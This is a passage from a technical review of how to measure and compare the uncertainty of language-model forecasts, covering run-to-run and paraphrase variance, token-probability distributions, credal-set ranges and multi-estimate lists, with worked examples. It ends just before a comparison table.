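| Fezzi | Median standard deviation, 1.8 to 2.2 points | About 2 points | About 7 points |
| *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* | Average standard deviation, 4.1 points | 4.1 | 14 |
| *The Corroboration Illusion* | Average difference, 6 points | About 5 | 18 |
| *Hearsay or Fact?* | Average difference, 8 to 10 points | 7 to 9 | 25 to 31 |

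These models answered different questions, so the table doesn't rank them. It does suggest that a 30-point range would usually be much wider than the run-to-run spread of a recent commercial model. Fezzi's figure may be unusually low because the models could recall many of the trials, and recalling a trial's outcome would make their forecasts vary less. Given only a trial's design, Claude Opus 5.5 produced the exact registry number for 69 percent of the 675 trials from which the 150 came.

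The median also hides how differently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved. Its median standard deviation was about 2 points, like the others, but its estimates stayed the same in 43 percent of forecasts and jumped between 0 and 100 in 21 percent. Three answers of 0 and three of 100 have a standard deviation of 55 points, so the individual estimates are worth looking at as well as the summary.

### Rewordings

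To measure the paraphrase spread, a researcher writes several versions of the question, runs each one repeatedly, averages the answers for each version, and takes the standard deviation of those averages. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the versions to share the same task, inserted content, answer format and amount of reasoning. By that standard, switching from percentages to decimals belongs in a separate comparison because it changes the answer format.

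*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts two versions of a test question as equivalent if they have the same correct answer and no necessary information is missing. The answer to a forecasting question isn't known yet, so the natural test is whether the answer to both versions would be yes in exactly the same circumstances. "Will the harbor reopen by 1 March?" and "Will ships be able to dock again by 1 March?" could fail this test because the authorities might reopen the harbor only to small boats. A difference between the two averages might then reflect a real difference between the events.

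Running each version only once mixes the effect of the wording with ordinary run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they treat their figure for wording as an upper limit. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise with ten runs of one wording, and wording effects with 30 prompts at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully solve the problem, because the software then returns the most likely answer, which can change even when the distribution barely does. Suppose one wording gives "40" a probability of 0.51 and "50" a probability of 0.49, and another wording swaps them. The answers at temperature 0 differ by 10 points, although the averages, 44.9 and 45.1, are almost the same.

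Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers far more than repeating it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that watch a robot and score its progress on a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten identical requests, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Scoring robots is very different from forecasting, but the result shows that a model that gives consistent scores under one wording can still be sensitive to paraphrasing.

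### The number-token distribution

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, built a forecasting system that derives both a probability and a range from the tokens GPT-4o might write. The model's service returns $w_i$, the logarithm of the probability of the token for each candidate percentage $P_i$, and the system calculates a weighted average and a weighted standard deviation:

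$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i e^{w_i} P_i}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}, \qquad \hat{U} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i e^{w_i}(P_i - \hat{P})^2}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}}$$

The harbor's distribution (0.5 on "40", 0.3 on "45", 0.1 each on "35" and "50") has a mean of 42 percent and a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If the model writes its number without reasoning first, the mean and standard deviation of many runs at temperature 1 must approach these figures, so we learn nothing new about the model when the sampling and token-probability spreads agree.

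Changing the temperature breaks that agreement. For the same four numbers, the standard deviation of sampled answers is 0 at temperature 0, about 2.8 at 0.5, and about 4.8 at 2. Soru and Marshall set the temperature as low as the service allowed, and their forecasts varied by no more than 1 percent across runs, even though the system still reported an uncertainty for each forecast. Temperature 1 is the natural setting for comparisons because it leaves the model's distribution unmodified, but researchers can't always choose it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, accepts no temperature setting. Answers can also vary at temperature 0, where Gemini 3.6 Flash had a median standard deviation of about 2 points in Fezzi's experiment.

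On 72 events, Soru and Marshall's system had an average squared error of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. This only weakly supports the token ranges, since the system also searched the news and adjusted its probabilities using earlier outcomes. The outcomes also couldn't have shown whether the ranges had the right width, because each event happens at most once.

Many numbers take more than one token. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, work out the distribution for such numbers in four steps:

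1. List the most probable tokens at each position of the number.
2. Join them into every possible sequence, and drop those that aren't valid numbers.
3. Add the log probabilities along each sequence, and combine different spellings of one value, such as "0.65" and ".65".
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Gong and Castro Fernandez had GPT-4o predict 2,096 correlations between pairs of variables. The correlations were known, so the researchers could check the interval widths. They smoothed the token distributions and adjusted the smoothing on 300 other correlations. The resulting 95 percent intervals contained the observed value 89 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under a standard smoothing rule, so much of the final width came from the adjustment rather than the model's token probabilities. This adjustment isn't possible for a one-time event such as the harbor's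 reopening.

Gong and Castro Fernandez also asked GPT-4o to state a standard deviation directly, and it wrote 0.1 in 74 percent of cases. They explain this as a default that follows from assuming a sample of 100 observations. If they are right, a model's stated spread can be a default value that hardly depends on the question.

### Round numbers and split digits

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 movie reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98 percent), and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. It used at most 12 values on any of the study's four datasets. Answers were similarly concentrated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when either model reasoned first, and when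 the scale ran from 0 to 9.

To recover finer differences, Merdjanovska and colleagues weight each possible digit by its probability. If $p_d$ is the probability that the tens digit is $d$, and $q_d$ the probability that the units digit is $d$, the confidence is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,(10\,p_d + q_d)$$

This produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per dataset. The new values had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the stated ones and were somewhat better at identifying which labels to trust, so the extra detail wasn't just noise. But because the formula yields an average, it gives a more precise value for the model's confidence and doesn't measure the width of the spread.

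The formula also treats the two digits as independent, which Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. The service reports probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model wrote. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 39 or 40. The true average is 39.5, but the formula gives 44 if the model wrote "3" first (an average of 35 from the tens digit plus 9 from the units digit) and 35 if it wrote "4" (35 plus 0).

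The error is worse for a width. Combining the units digit from "39" with both possible tens digits gives 39 and 49, which have a standard deviation of 5 points instead of the correct 0.5. Gong and Castro Fernandez's procedure makes the same error if it takes all its tokens from a single written answer. Avoiding the error requires sending the model a separate request for each likely first digit.

Rounding can hide or enlarge a small spread. Estimates distributed uniformly between 41 and 44 become a mixture of 40s and 45s when rounded to the nearest five, which raises their standard deviation from 0.9 points to 2.5. Rounding has little effect on wide spreads. For values distributed uniformly between 30 and 60, it raises the standard deviation only from 8.7 to 8.9.

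Two remedies are to average several runs and to change the scale. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four sampled confidence values from Qwen3-32B, the share of results on the five most common values fell from 92 to 45 percent. Dai and Wang found that a 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones better than a 0–100 scale for every model they tested. Each step on the 0–20 scale equals 5 percentage points, so little of the detail that the models were using is lost.

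### Why an answer-token probability has no width

A token probability of 0.7 on "Yes" lies above a stated range of 30 to 60 percent, but it is a single number and has no width to compare with the range's 30 points. Sampled "Yes" and "No" replies vary, but their variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which depends only on the 0.7. A mixture of probabilities spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 would give the same variance as one with all its weight on 0.7, because both average 0.7. If this variance counted as width, every event with a probability near 50 percent would have a wide range, even the toss of a coin known to be fair.

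A set of answer-token probabilities can have a width, such as its standard deviation. If three wordings of the harbor question gave "Yes" probabilities of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.8, their standard deviation would be 13 percentage points, which measures how sensitive the answer is to wording.

Even comparing locations needs care. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7, "No" has 0.2 and other tokens share the rest, the probability of "Yes" among the two valid answers is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Token probabilities also don't reliably match known chances. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as a request to roll a six-sided die. The models always gave a valid result, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones.

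The text before an answer also strongly affects the answer's token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tests five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. It measures the answer's token probability after a bare question and after a prompt that asks for a guess and its probability. On average, the token probability rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the other prompt. The paper also compares how far the stated confidence and the token probability were from actual accuracy. After the bare question, the two errors differed by 0.304 on average, and changing the prompt moved that difference by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt changed which of the two measures was better calibrated.

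Most of the change came from the instruction, and little came from where the answer began. The free-text format also contributed. When models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, the shift was 0.057 or less for four of the five, so a plain "Yes" or "No" may be more stable than these averages suggest. The study didn't test models that reason before answering, but its results are still a good reason to read token probabilities under the same prompt that produces the sampled estimates, and to publish that prompt in full.

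### How the variances add up

The law of total variance splits the variation in a model's estimates into parts that add up. If $X$ is the number the model writes and $w$ is the wording of the question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid w)]}_{\text{between runs}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[X \mid w])}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

The first term is the variance among runs of the same wording, averaged over wordings, and the second is the variance of the wordings' averages. Adding the terms this way works for variances but not for standard deviations.

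In the harbor example, the three wordings averaged 42, 38 and 55, and the variance of these averages is 79. Part of that variance is chance, because each average comes from only ten runs. If every wording has the same run-to-run variance as the first, 17.8, chance contributes about 17.8/10, or 1.8, which leaves 77 for the wording. Adding the run-to-run variance of 17.8 gives a total of 95, or a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The ten runs of the first wording alone had a standard deviation of 4.2, far below the stated range's 8.7, but the total that includes rewordings is slightly above it.

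However, three wordings are too few for a firm conclusion. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for their standard deviation runs from about 5 to 56 points. Narrowing that interval much would require more wordings, since more runs per wording would have little effect.

Wording accounts for about 80 percent of the harbor's total variance. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) convert written answers to points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then calculate a similar share. They argue that the share should be small if a model responds to a question's meaning rather than its phrasing. A researcher who combines many questions also needs to keep the differences between questions out of the total, or the gap between an easy forecast and a hard one would count as instability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)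 does this by sampling several answers to each question.

When a model reasons in writing before it gives a number, the variation between runs has two parts of its own. With $z$ for the chain of reasoning,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X \mid w) = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid w, z) \mid w]}_{\text{number token, given the reasoning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[X \mid w, z] \mid w)}_{\text{between chains of reasoning}}$$

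Suppose that in half of its runs, a model writes mostly about the repair crews' progress and then gives "55" a probability of 0.9, with 0.05 each on "50" and "60". In the other half, it writes mostly about the weather and gives "35" a probability of 0.9, with 0.05 each on "30" and "40". Within each run, the number-token distribution has a variance of 2.5, or a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The difference between the two averages, 55 and 35, adds a variance of 100. The answers from repeated runs therefore have a standard deviation of 10.1 points, about six times that of the number-token distribution in any single run.

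Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured part of this effect in models grading text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score tokens averaged 0.103 when it graded immediately and 0.039 when it explained its reasoning first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's commitment to one line of reasoning. They always followed the most probable line, so they didn't measure how much the scores would vary between lines. The narrower distribution doesn't establish that reasoning made the models' grades more stable overall.

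*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines a reasoning model's overall answer distribution as a sum over all its possible chains, each weighted by its probability. Skipping the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the model then gives a different distribution. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also separates uncertainty about a question from uncertainty given a particular chain. A better procedure is to sample perhaps twenty chains, record the number-token distribution at the end of each, and average the twenty distributions. This requires access to token probabilities, which Merdjanovska and colleagues, for example, couldn't get for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without them, a researcher can measure the total variance across runs but can't separate the variance within chains from the variance between chains.

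### Measures of agreement

Once the spreads are on one scale, several measures can show how well they agree. Three of them apply to a single question with a stated range from $L$ to $U$.

| Measure | Calculation | Harbor, ten runs of one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Width ratio | $\sqrt{12}\,s / (U-L)$ | 0.49 |
| Share inside | Fraction of estimates between $L$ and $U$ | 100 percent |
| Overlap | Length that the stated range and the sampled range share, divided by the length they cover together | 0.50 |

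The width ratio ignores location. Ten estimates around 80 percent with the same standard deviation would also have a ratio of 0.49, even though none would be inside the stated range. The share of estimates inside the range accounts for location but not for width, so it favors wide ranges. A model that always stated "0 to 100 percent" would get a perfect score, as would a model that stated "30 to 60 percent" and then wrote 40 every time.

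Overlap reflects both the location and width of the ranges, but it also depends on the number of runs. If the runs' estimates were drawn uniformly from exactly the stated range, overlap would average 0.67 for five runs and 0.82 for ten. It is also zero for any two ranges that don't touch, whether they are 5 or 50 points apart.

The harbor's overlap of 0.50 is low even for ten runs. If the estimates were uniform on 30 to 60, ten of them would span 15 points or less only about 1 percent of the time. If the model rounded them to the nearest five, the chance would rise to about 4 percent. The narrow spread between runs is therefore probably not due to chance, though rounding weakens the evidence.

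With many questions, a researcher can also rank the questions by stated range width and by the standard deviation of repeated estimates, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A high correlation would mean that the model states wider ranges for questions on which its estimates vary more. The stated ranges could still be far too wide, since multiplying every width by ten wouldn't change the correlation. Noisy standard deviations from a few runs pull the correlation toward zero, and many tied widths can do the same when models often give round numbers.

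Because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 100 percent, the width of a model's stated range can also correlate with the spread of its repeated estimates even if the model produces the two in unrelated ways. Around an estimate of 2 percent, for example, neither has much room to extend downward. Both therefore tend to be small for very unlikely or very likely events and larger in the middle. Comparing only questions with similar average estimates removes most of this effect.

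## Asking for lower and upper probabilities, and building them from several runs

Researchers can get a probability range for an event by asking the model to state one, or by collecting several point estimates and taking the smallest and largest. Yang and colleagues, who presented their work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, did both with the same models. They wanted to separate what they call first-order and second-order uncertainty. First-order uncertainty arises when a question is vague enough to have several correct answers. Second-order uncertainty is all other uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce. They propose that the width of a probability range measures second-order uncertainty.

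### The prompt and its check

The prompt contains a question, a list of candidate answers, and instructions to give a lower and an upper probability that each answer is correct, with the lower probabilities adding up to no more than 1. For open-ended questions, the model first writes the list of candidates itself.

Software checks the reply and repeats the request if the check fails. At least one probability function fits all the ranges when the lower probabilities add up to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1. Yang and colleagues enforce only the first condition, because their score for a whole list of answers doesn't use the upper probabilities.

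Ranges can meet both conditions and still be incoherent. The incoherent pair from earlier, 30 to 60 percent for the harbor reopening and 50 to 60 percent for it staying closed, would pass because the lower probabilities add up to 0.8 and the upper ones to 1.2. Passing is also weak evidence that the model's opinion is coherent, since the prompt includes the rule and the software discards replies that break it.

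### One number for imprecision

The score comes from Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, and its name is maximum mean imprecision (MMI). In the version that Yang and colleagues use, it is the largest gap between upper and lower probability for any event $A$, where an event is any group of candidate answers:

$$\mathrm{MMI} = \max_{A}\left(\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\right) \le 1 - \sum_{y}\underline{P}(y)$$

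The upper probability of $A$ is one minus the lower probability of "not $A$", so the gap is $1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A) - \underline{P}(A)$. The lower probability of a group of answers is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities, so subtracting the sum over all answers instead gives a result at least as large, which is the bound on the right.

For a yes-or-no question with a range of 30 to 60 percent for "yes", there are four events:

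| Event | Lower | Upper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The harbor reopens | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The harbor stays closed | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| One or the other | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The MMI is 0.3, and the bound is $1 - (0.3 + 0.4)$, also 0.3. When there are two answers and the ranges are coherent, the MMI and the bound both always equal the width of the stated range. For the incoherent reply above, the bound is 0.2, although one stated range is 30 points wide and the other is 10.

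The number of events doubles with each extra answer, so Yang and colleagues use the bound as an approximation when they score a whole list. The approximation can be poor. If each of three answers has a range of 0.2 to 0.4, the largest gap is 0.2 but the bound is 0.4. Raising all the upper probabilities to 0.6 doubles the largest gap but leaves the bound unchanged.

The bound can also be above zero when there is no imprecision. Suppose a model gives exactly 0.4 to one listed answer and exactly 0.3 to another, and leaves the remaining 0.3 for unlisted answers. Both ranges have zero width, yet the bound is 0.3. This reply violates the second condition, because the upper probabilities add up to only 0.7, but the software doesn't enforce that condition. For questions about a single answer, such as whether the model's chosen answer is right, Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the width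 of that answer's range.

### A range from several runs

In the second method, the model gives each candidate answer a single probability, and the researchers repeat the request with different random seeds or send it to different models. The credal set consists of the resulting probability functions and all their weighted averages, so each answer's lower and upper probabilities are its smallest and largest estimates.

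The ten harbor runs would give a range of 35 to 50 percent, half as wide as the stated range. This range ignores how often each number came up, so the single 50 counts as much as the five 40s. Averaging the runs would instead weight each number by its frequency, treating them as a precise mixture and giving 42 percent. Both methods use the same estimates, and the researcher decides whether to keep the weights.

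The two methods also use prompts that request different probabilities. Stated ranges come from a prompt for the probability that an answer is correct, while repeated runs use a prompt for the probability that each answer comes up as a reply, with the added instruction that correct answers should generally get higher probabilities. A common mistake, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, is a likely reply even though it is certainly wrong. If the two ranges differ, the wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The number of runs is another possible reason, since the five that Yang and colleagues use for real questions will usually miss the ends of the full spread.

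### Random noise and missing knowledge

To test whether the width of the range depends on what the model knows, Yang and colleagues built a task in which they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5-mini was given examples of transformed words and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new word. The rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that A becomes N, and then shifts the letters one position around the word. Afterwards, each letter becomes lower case with probability $p$. The grading ignores case, so several versions of the output are correct.

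$p$ controls first-order uncertainty, because the lowercasing is random and the model can't predict it however many examples it sees. The number of examples controls second-order uncertainty, because more examples help the model find the rule. Each setting had 25 runs, with five random seeds for each of five sets of examples. The researchers first varied $p$ from 0 to 0.5 with 80 examples, then fixed $p$ at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80.

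| Score | More lowercasing | More examples |
|---|---|---|
| One minus a single stated confidence | Rose roughly in a straight line | Stayed high, though errors fell |
| Spread of betting prices over answers | Rose roughly in a straight line | Not reported |
| Stated range | Nearly flat | Fell along with errors |
| Range from runs | Nearly flat | Fell |
| Possibility score | Rose somewhat, then leveled off | Fell |

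Each answer's betting price is the most the model would pay for a ticket worth $1 if that answer is correct, and the prices must add up to $1. A possibility score rates how plausible an answer is, and several answers can have the top score of 1.

Each kind of range therefore changed with the factor it was meant to measure and was mostly unaffected by the other. The two may still have differed in size. In the appendix's plot, the score for the range from runs stays between roughly 0.50 and 0.65, while the error rate varies between about 0.5 and 0.1. The runs still disagreed widely after the model had mostly learned the rule, so a falling score doesn't show that its level measures how much the model doesn't know.

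### Which range better identifies wrong answers

Yang and colleagues tested on real questions whether the width of a range identifies wrong answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and MAQA and AmbigQA, which contain open-ended questions, some of them ambiguous. The table covers MMLU-Pro and the unambiguous questions from the other two. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each figure is an average over five repeats with 200 questions per dataset.

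| Model and questions | Single confidence | Stated range | Range from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

The range from five runs did better than the stated range on all three datasets for GPT-5 and worse on all three for Gemini. The difference for GPT-5 on MAQA is too small to mean much. The largest difference, 0.115 for Gemini on AmbigQA, is unstable because the five-run score had a standard deviation of 0.047 across repeats. Even so, neither range is better for both models. The stated range has the best average rank of the ten methods in the comparison, and it needs only one reply per question instead of five.

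A stated range identified errors about as well as a single percentage for GPT-5, but it raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 for Gemini.

These results don't show whether the two ranges agree, because two widths can identify errors equally well but rank the questions differently by uncertainty. For example, given two wrong and two right answers, one score might rank them, from most to least uncertain, as first wrong, first right, second wrong, second right. The other might rank them as second wrong, second right, first wrong, first right. Both scores would have an AUROC of 0.75, but the correlation between their rankings would be −0.6.

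Yang and colleagues collected both stated ranges and ranges from several runs, so their study comes closer than most to comparing the two. But they don't compare them question by question in the main text or the appendix, and they don't report how the widths correlate or how much the ranges overlap.

### Is a wide range a sign of ignorance?

Yang and colleagues' best evidence that a wide range indicates ignorance is the letter experiment, because they changed what the model could know and the width changed with it. In a second test, they compared the model's distribution over answers with estimates of how often each answer occurs together with its question in a large collection of text. Stated ranges tended to be wider when the two were further apart. But the frequencies are only a stand-in for the truth, and a model can be far from them because it is confidently mistaken.

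In the results on real questions, width may be a proxy for the level of confidence. If a model gives its answer a lower probability of 0.9, the range can't be wider than 0.1. Confident answers are more often right, so narrow ranges would go with right answers even if width added no further information. GPT-5's similar scores for ranges and single percentages fit this explanation. The letter experiment is evidence that the explanation is incomplete, because lowercasing lowered the model's stated confidence but barely changed the width. To settle this for real questions, one could compare answers with the same point estimate and check whether those with wider ranges are still wrong more often.

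Another possibility is that models have learned when a wide range sounds appropriate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that hedging phrases such as "I am not very sure" may reflect a learned style of communication instead of what the model knows. The same may be true of numerical ranges, since a model could write narrower ranges after 80 examples because forecasters with more data usually do. A variant of the letter task could test this by adding examples that contradict one another. The ranges should stay wide if their width measures ignorance of the rule, but narrow if it only follows the number of examples.

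It is also hard to train a model to report its range honestly. Proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for stating its true probability when that probability is a single number. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, cite earlier impossibility results for deterministic scoring rules when the forecast is a set of probabilities. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary forecast scoring has taught a model to state a range of the right width.

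Even if width does measure ignorance, the letter experiment is as consistent with a precise mixture as with a credal set. Someone who doesn't know how often letters become lower case might give equal weight to every rate from 0 to 1, a mixture with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If they then see 80 letters, 20 of them in lower case, and update by the rules of probability, the standard deviation falls to about 5 points. This person has an exact credence throughout, and their mixture narrows with evidence just as a credal set might.

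The result is harder to apply to forecasts. Yang and colleagues define a question as having no first-order uncertainty if it contains enough information to fix a single correct answer. That works for trivia, where questions have several correct answers mainly because their wording is vague. The harbor question will have exactly one correct answer on 1 March, but nothing in the question fixes it in February. Some of the doubt comes from facts that the model could look up, such as the repair schedule, and some from weather that nobody can yet predict. The experiments don't show how much of each kind of doubt a stated range for a forecast would include.

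### Which answer the model picks

Yang and colleagues also compared the ranges with the models' choices on AmbigQA, using two rules for picking one answer. The maximin rule picks the answer with the highest lower probability, and the maximax rule picks the one with the highest upper probability. The researchers also tried picking the answer with the highest single probability, and a rule that averages probabilities over several clarified versions of the question. The maximin rule agreed with the models' answers most often.

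This agreement is weaker evidence for credal sets than it seems, because the rules frequently pick the same answer. If one answer has a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and every other answer is below 0.4, the maximin, maximax and midpoint rules all pick the first. The rules disagree only in cases such as 0.35 to 0.45 for one answer and 0.20 to 0.70 for another, where maximin picks the first but maximax and the midpoint rule pick the second.

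The rules also used numbers from different prompts. Maximin may have predicted the model's choices better than the highest single probability did because the prompt for ranges produces better numbers, rather than because the model is cautious about imprecise probabilities. Comparing maximin with a rule that picks the highest midpoint of the same ranges, only on questions where the two disagree, would rule out that explanation. A rule can also predict a model's choices even if the model doesn't use it to make them.

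### Ranges from five fine-tuned versions of a model

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built ranges from answer-token probabilities in several trained versions of one model, whereas Yang and colleagues built their second kind of range from numbers that models wrote. Manchingal and colleagues left the original model's weights unchanged and trained five adapters, small sets of additional weights that alter the model's behavior. They trained the adapters on resampled versions of the same data and varied their learning rates, sizes and positions in the network. For each candidate answer, they used the smallest and largest of the five probabilities as the lower and upper probability.

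The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it rules out any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability, and returns the rest. With ranges of 0.3 to 0.6 for the harbor reopening and 0.4 to 0.7 for it staying closed, it would return both. On a yes-or-no question, it commits only when the whole range lies on one side of 0.5.

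Such a range can be wide for a reason that has nothing to do with the subject. In one example, the model read a passage about Diwali and had to say what families make for the event. The five adapters' probabilities for starting the answer with "special" ran from 0.029 to 0.938. All five gave special food as the answer, but some were more likely to start it with a capital letter. When Manchingal and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning, the adapters' probabilities for the shared meaning ran from 0.776 to 0.872. The final range was 0.776 to 1, because the system raises the upper end by the probability of any answers it didn't write out. More than half of that width came from the incomplete search, and the rest from the adapters' disagreement.

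Manchingal and colleagues tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On two multiple-choice sets, the system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 percent of questions, and about 90 to 98 percent of those answers were correct. On the open-ended questions in CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, it committed to an answer 31 to 48 percent of the time with the original passages, but only 4 to 8 percent of the time when the researchers replaced them. As in the letter experiment, the ranges were wider when the model had less useful evidence.

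With many questions, they could also check the ranges against accuracy. They sorted the multiple-choice questions into 30 groups by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range. In 24 groups, the share of correct answers fell inside the average range, and in the other six it fell below the range. Four of those six were each the most confident group in their test and held 58 to 88 percent of that test's questions. So the ranges fit a smaller share of the questions than 24 out of 30 suggests.

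Manchingal and colleagues also used the same five adapters to compare a credal set with a baseline, a precise mixture that averages the adapters' probabilities with equal weights. They ranked questions by each method's uncertainty and measured accuracy on the most certain 80 percent. For Gemma-2-9B on CoQA, the credal set reached 85.0 percent and the average 84.5. The credal set's largest gains over the average were about 8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the multiple-choice sets and Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA. Ranking the mixture's questions by how much its members disagreed cut both gains to about 4 points. The mixture contains that disagreement but its average doesn't, so part of the credal set's advantage came from comparing it with the average alone.

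### Whose opinion is the set?

The original model has no adapters, and its own probability can fall outside the range that the five adapters produce. Manchingal and colleagues describe the set as a test of how sensitive the answers are to training choices that the data doesn't settle. They add that disagreement between adapters doesn't fully measure ignorance, because all five share the original model and can share its mistakes. Adding a sixth adapter could widen the range but not narrow it, even though the original model would be the same.

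The adapters can also agree because of training rather than knowledge about the question. The Gemma system committed to an answer for 97 percent of a set of harmful requests, compared with 38 percent of ordinary instructions. Its committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals, which safety training had made the most likely reply for every adapter. The narrow range therefore reflected a shared policy.

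The set can still describe the combined system, because both ends of each range affect what the system does when software runs all five adapters and applies the commitment rule. The philosophers' picture of a credal set as a committee then describes the program fairly literally. But the researchers chose the members and the rule, so the system's behavior can't show that a single language model has an opinion of this kind.

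The same question applies to Yang and colleagues' method, whether the runs come from several models or from one. In one experiment, they took the smallest and largest probabilities that GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave to each output of the letter task. That range measures disagreement among the models, each of which may have had an exact credence. When the runs come from one model, they all use the same weights and differ only in which tokens the software drew. The range then describes how that model's written estimates vary, and treating each estimate as a member of the model's credal set is an additional assumption.

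## Estimates listed in one answer compared with repeated answers

Yang and colleagues got their ranges from one answer that gives two limits, or from several answers that give one number each. A researcher can also ask for several estimates in a single answer and measure how far apart they are. This takes one call instead of five. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, An-Sheng Jhang collected lists, single estimates and some repeated calls from the same models, so we can check whether the numbers in a list vary as separate answers do.

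### One list, worked through

Jhang's prompt asks the model for five estimates of a statement's probability and a weight for each, reflecting how plausible the model finds it. The weights must sum to 1, which makes the answer a precise mixture, so a model that follows the instructions cannot express a credal set. An answer in this format is therefore not evidence that the model's opinion has the form of a mixture.

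A companion paper, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), reproduces the numbers from one such answer by OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. The prompt describes Tomasz, who is 34, hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide, and lists every bird species he sees. The statement is that Tomasz works as a long-haul truck driver and belongs to a nearby birdwatching club.

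| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 1 percent | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 2 percent | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| 3 percent | 0.15 | 0.450 |
| 5 percent | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.925 |

The weighted mean is 1.925 percent. In a separate call with a prompt for a single number, the model's answer was 2 percent. The within-answer spread, measured as the weighted standard deviation of the five estimates, is 1.3 percentage points. More than half of the variance comes from the estimate of 5 percent, although it has a tenth of the weight.

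Jhang warns that the five numbers are not independent samples, because they come from one call. The model writes each number with the earlier ones in its context. After "0.5%", "1%" and "2%", a larger number naturally continues the list, whatever the model would have written in a new conversation.

### Lists are wider than repeated answers

The questions in *Hearsay or Fact?* are everyday inferences, each pairing a short scene from an image caption with a statement that may be true of it. The dataset also supplies one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang asked for the statement's probability before and after adding the new sentence, always in separate calls, and tested 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its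 settings and the service that runs it. Jhang tested two small models run on a local computer, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on 240 scenes and the other configurations on 120.

For 20 of the scenes, Jhang sent every prompt a second time. The table compares the within-answer spread after new information with the average difference between two direct answers, in percentage points. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume the answers are normally distributed, in which case the average difference between two answers is 1.13 standard deviations.

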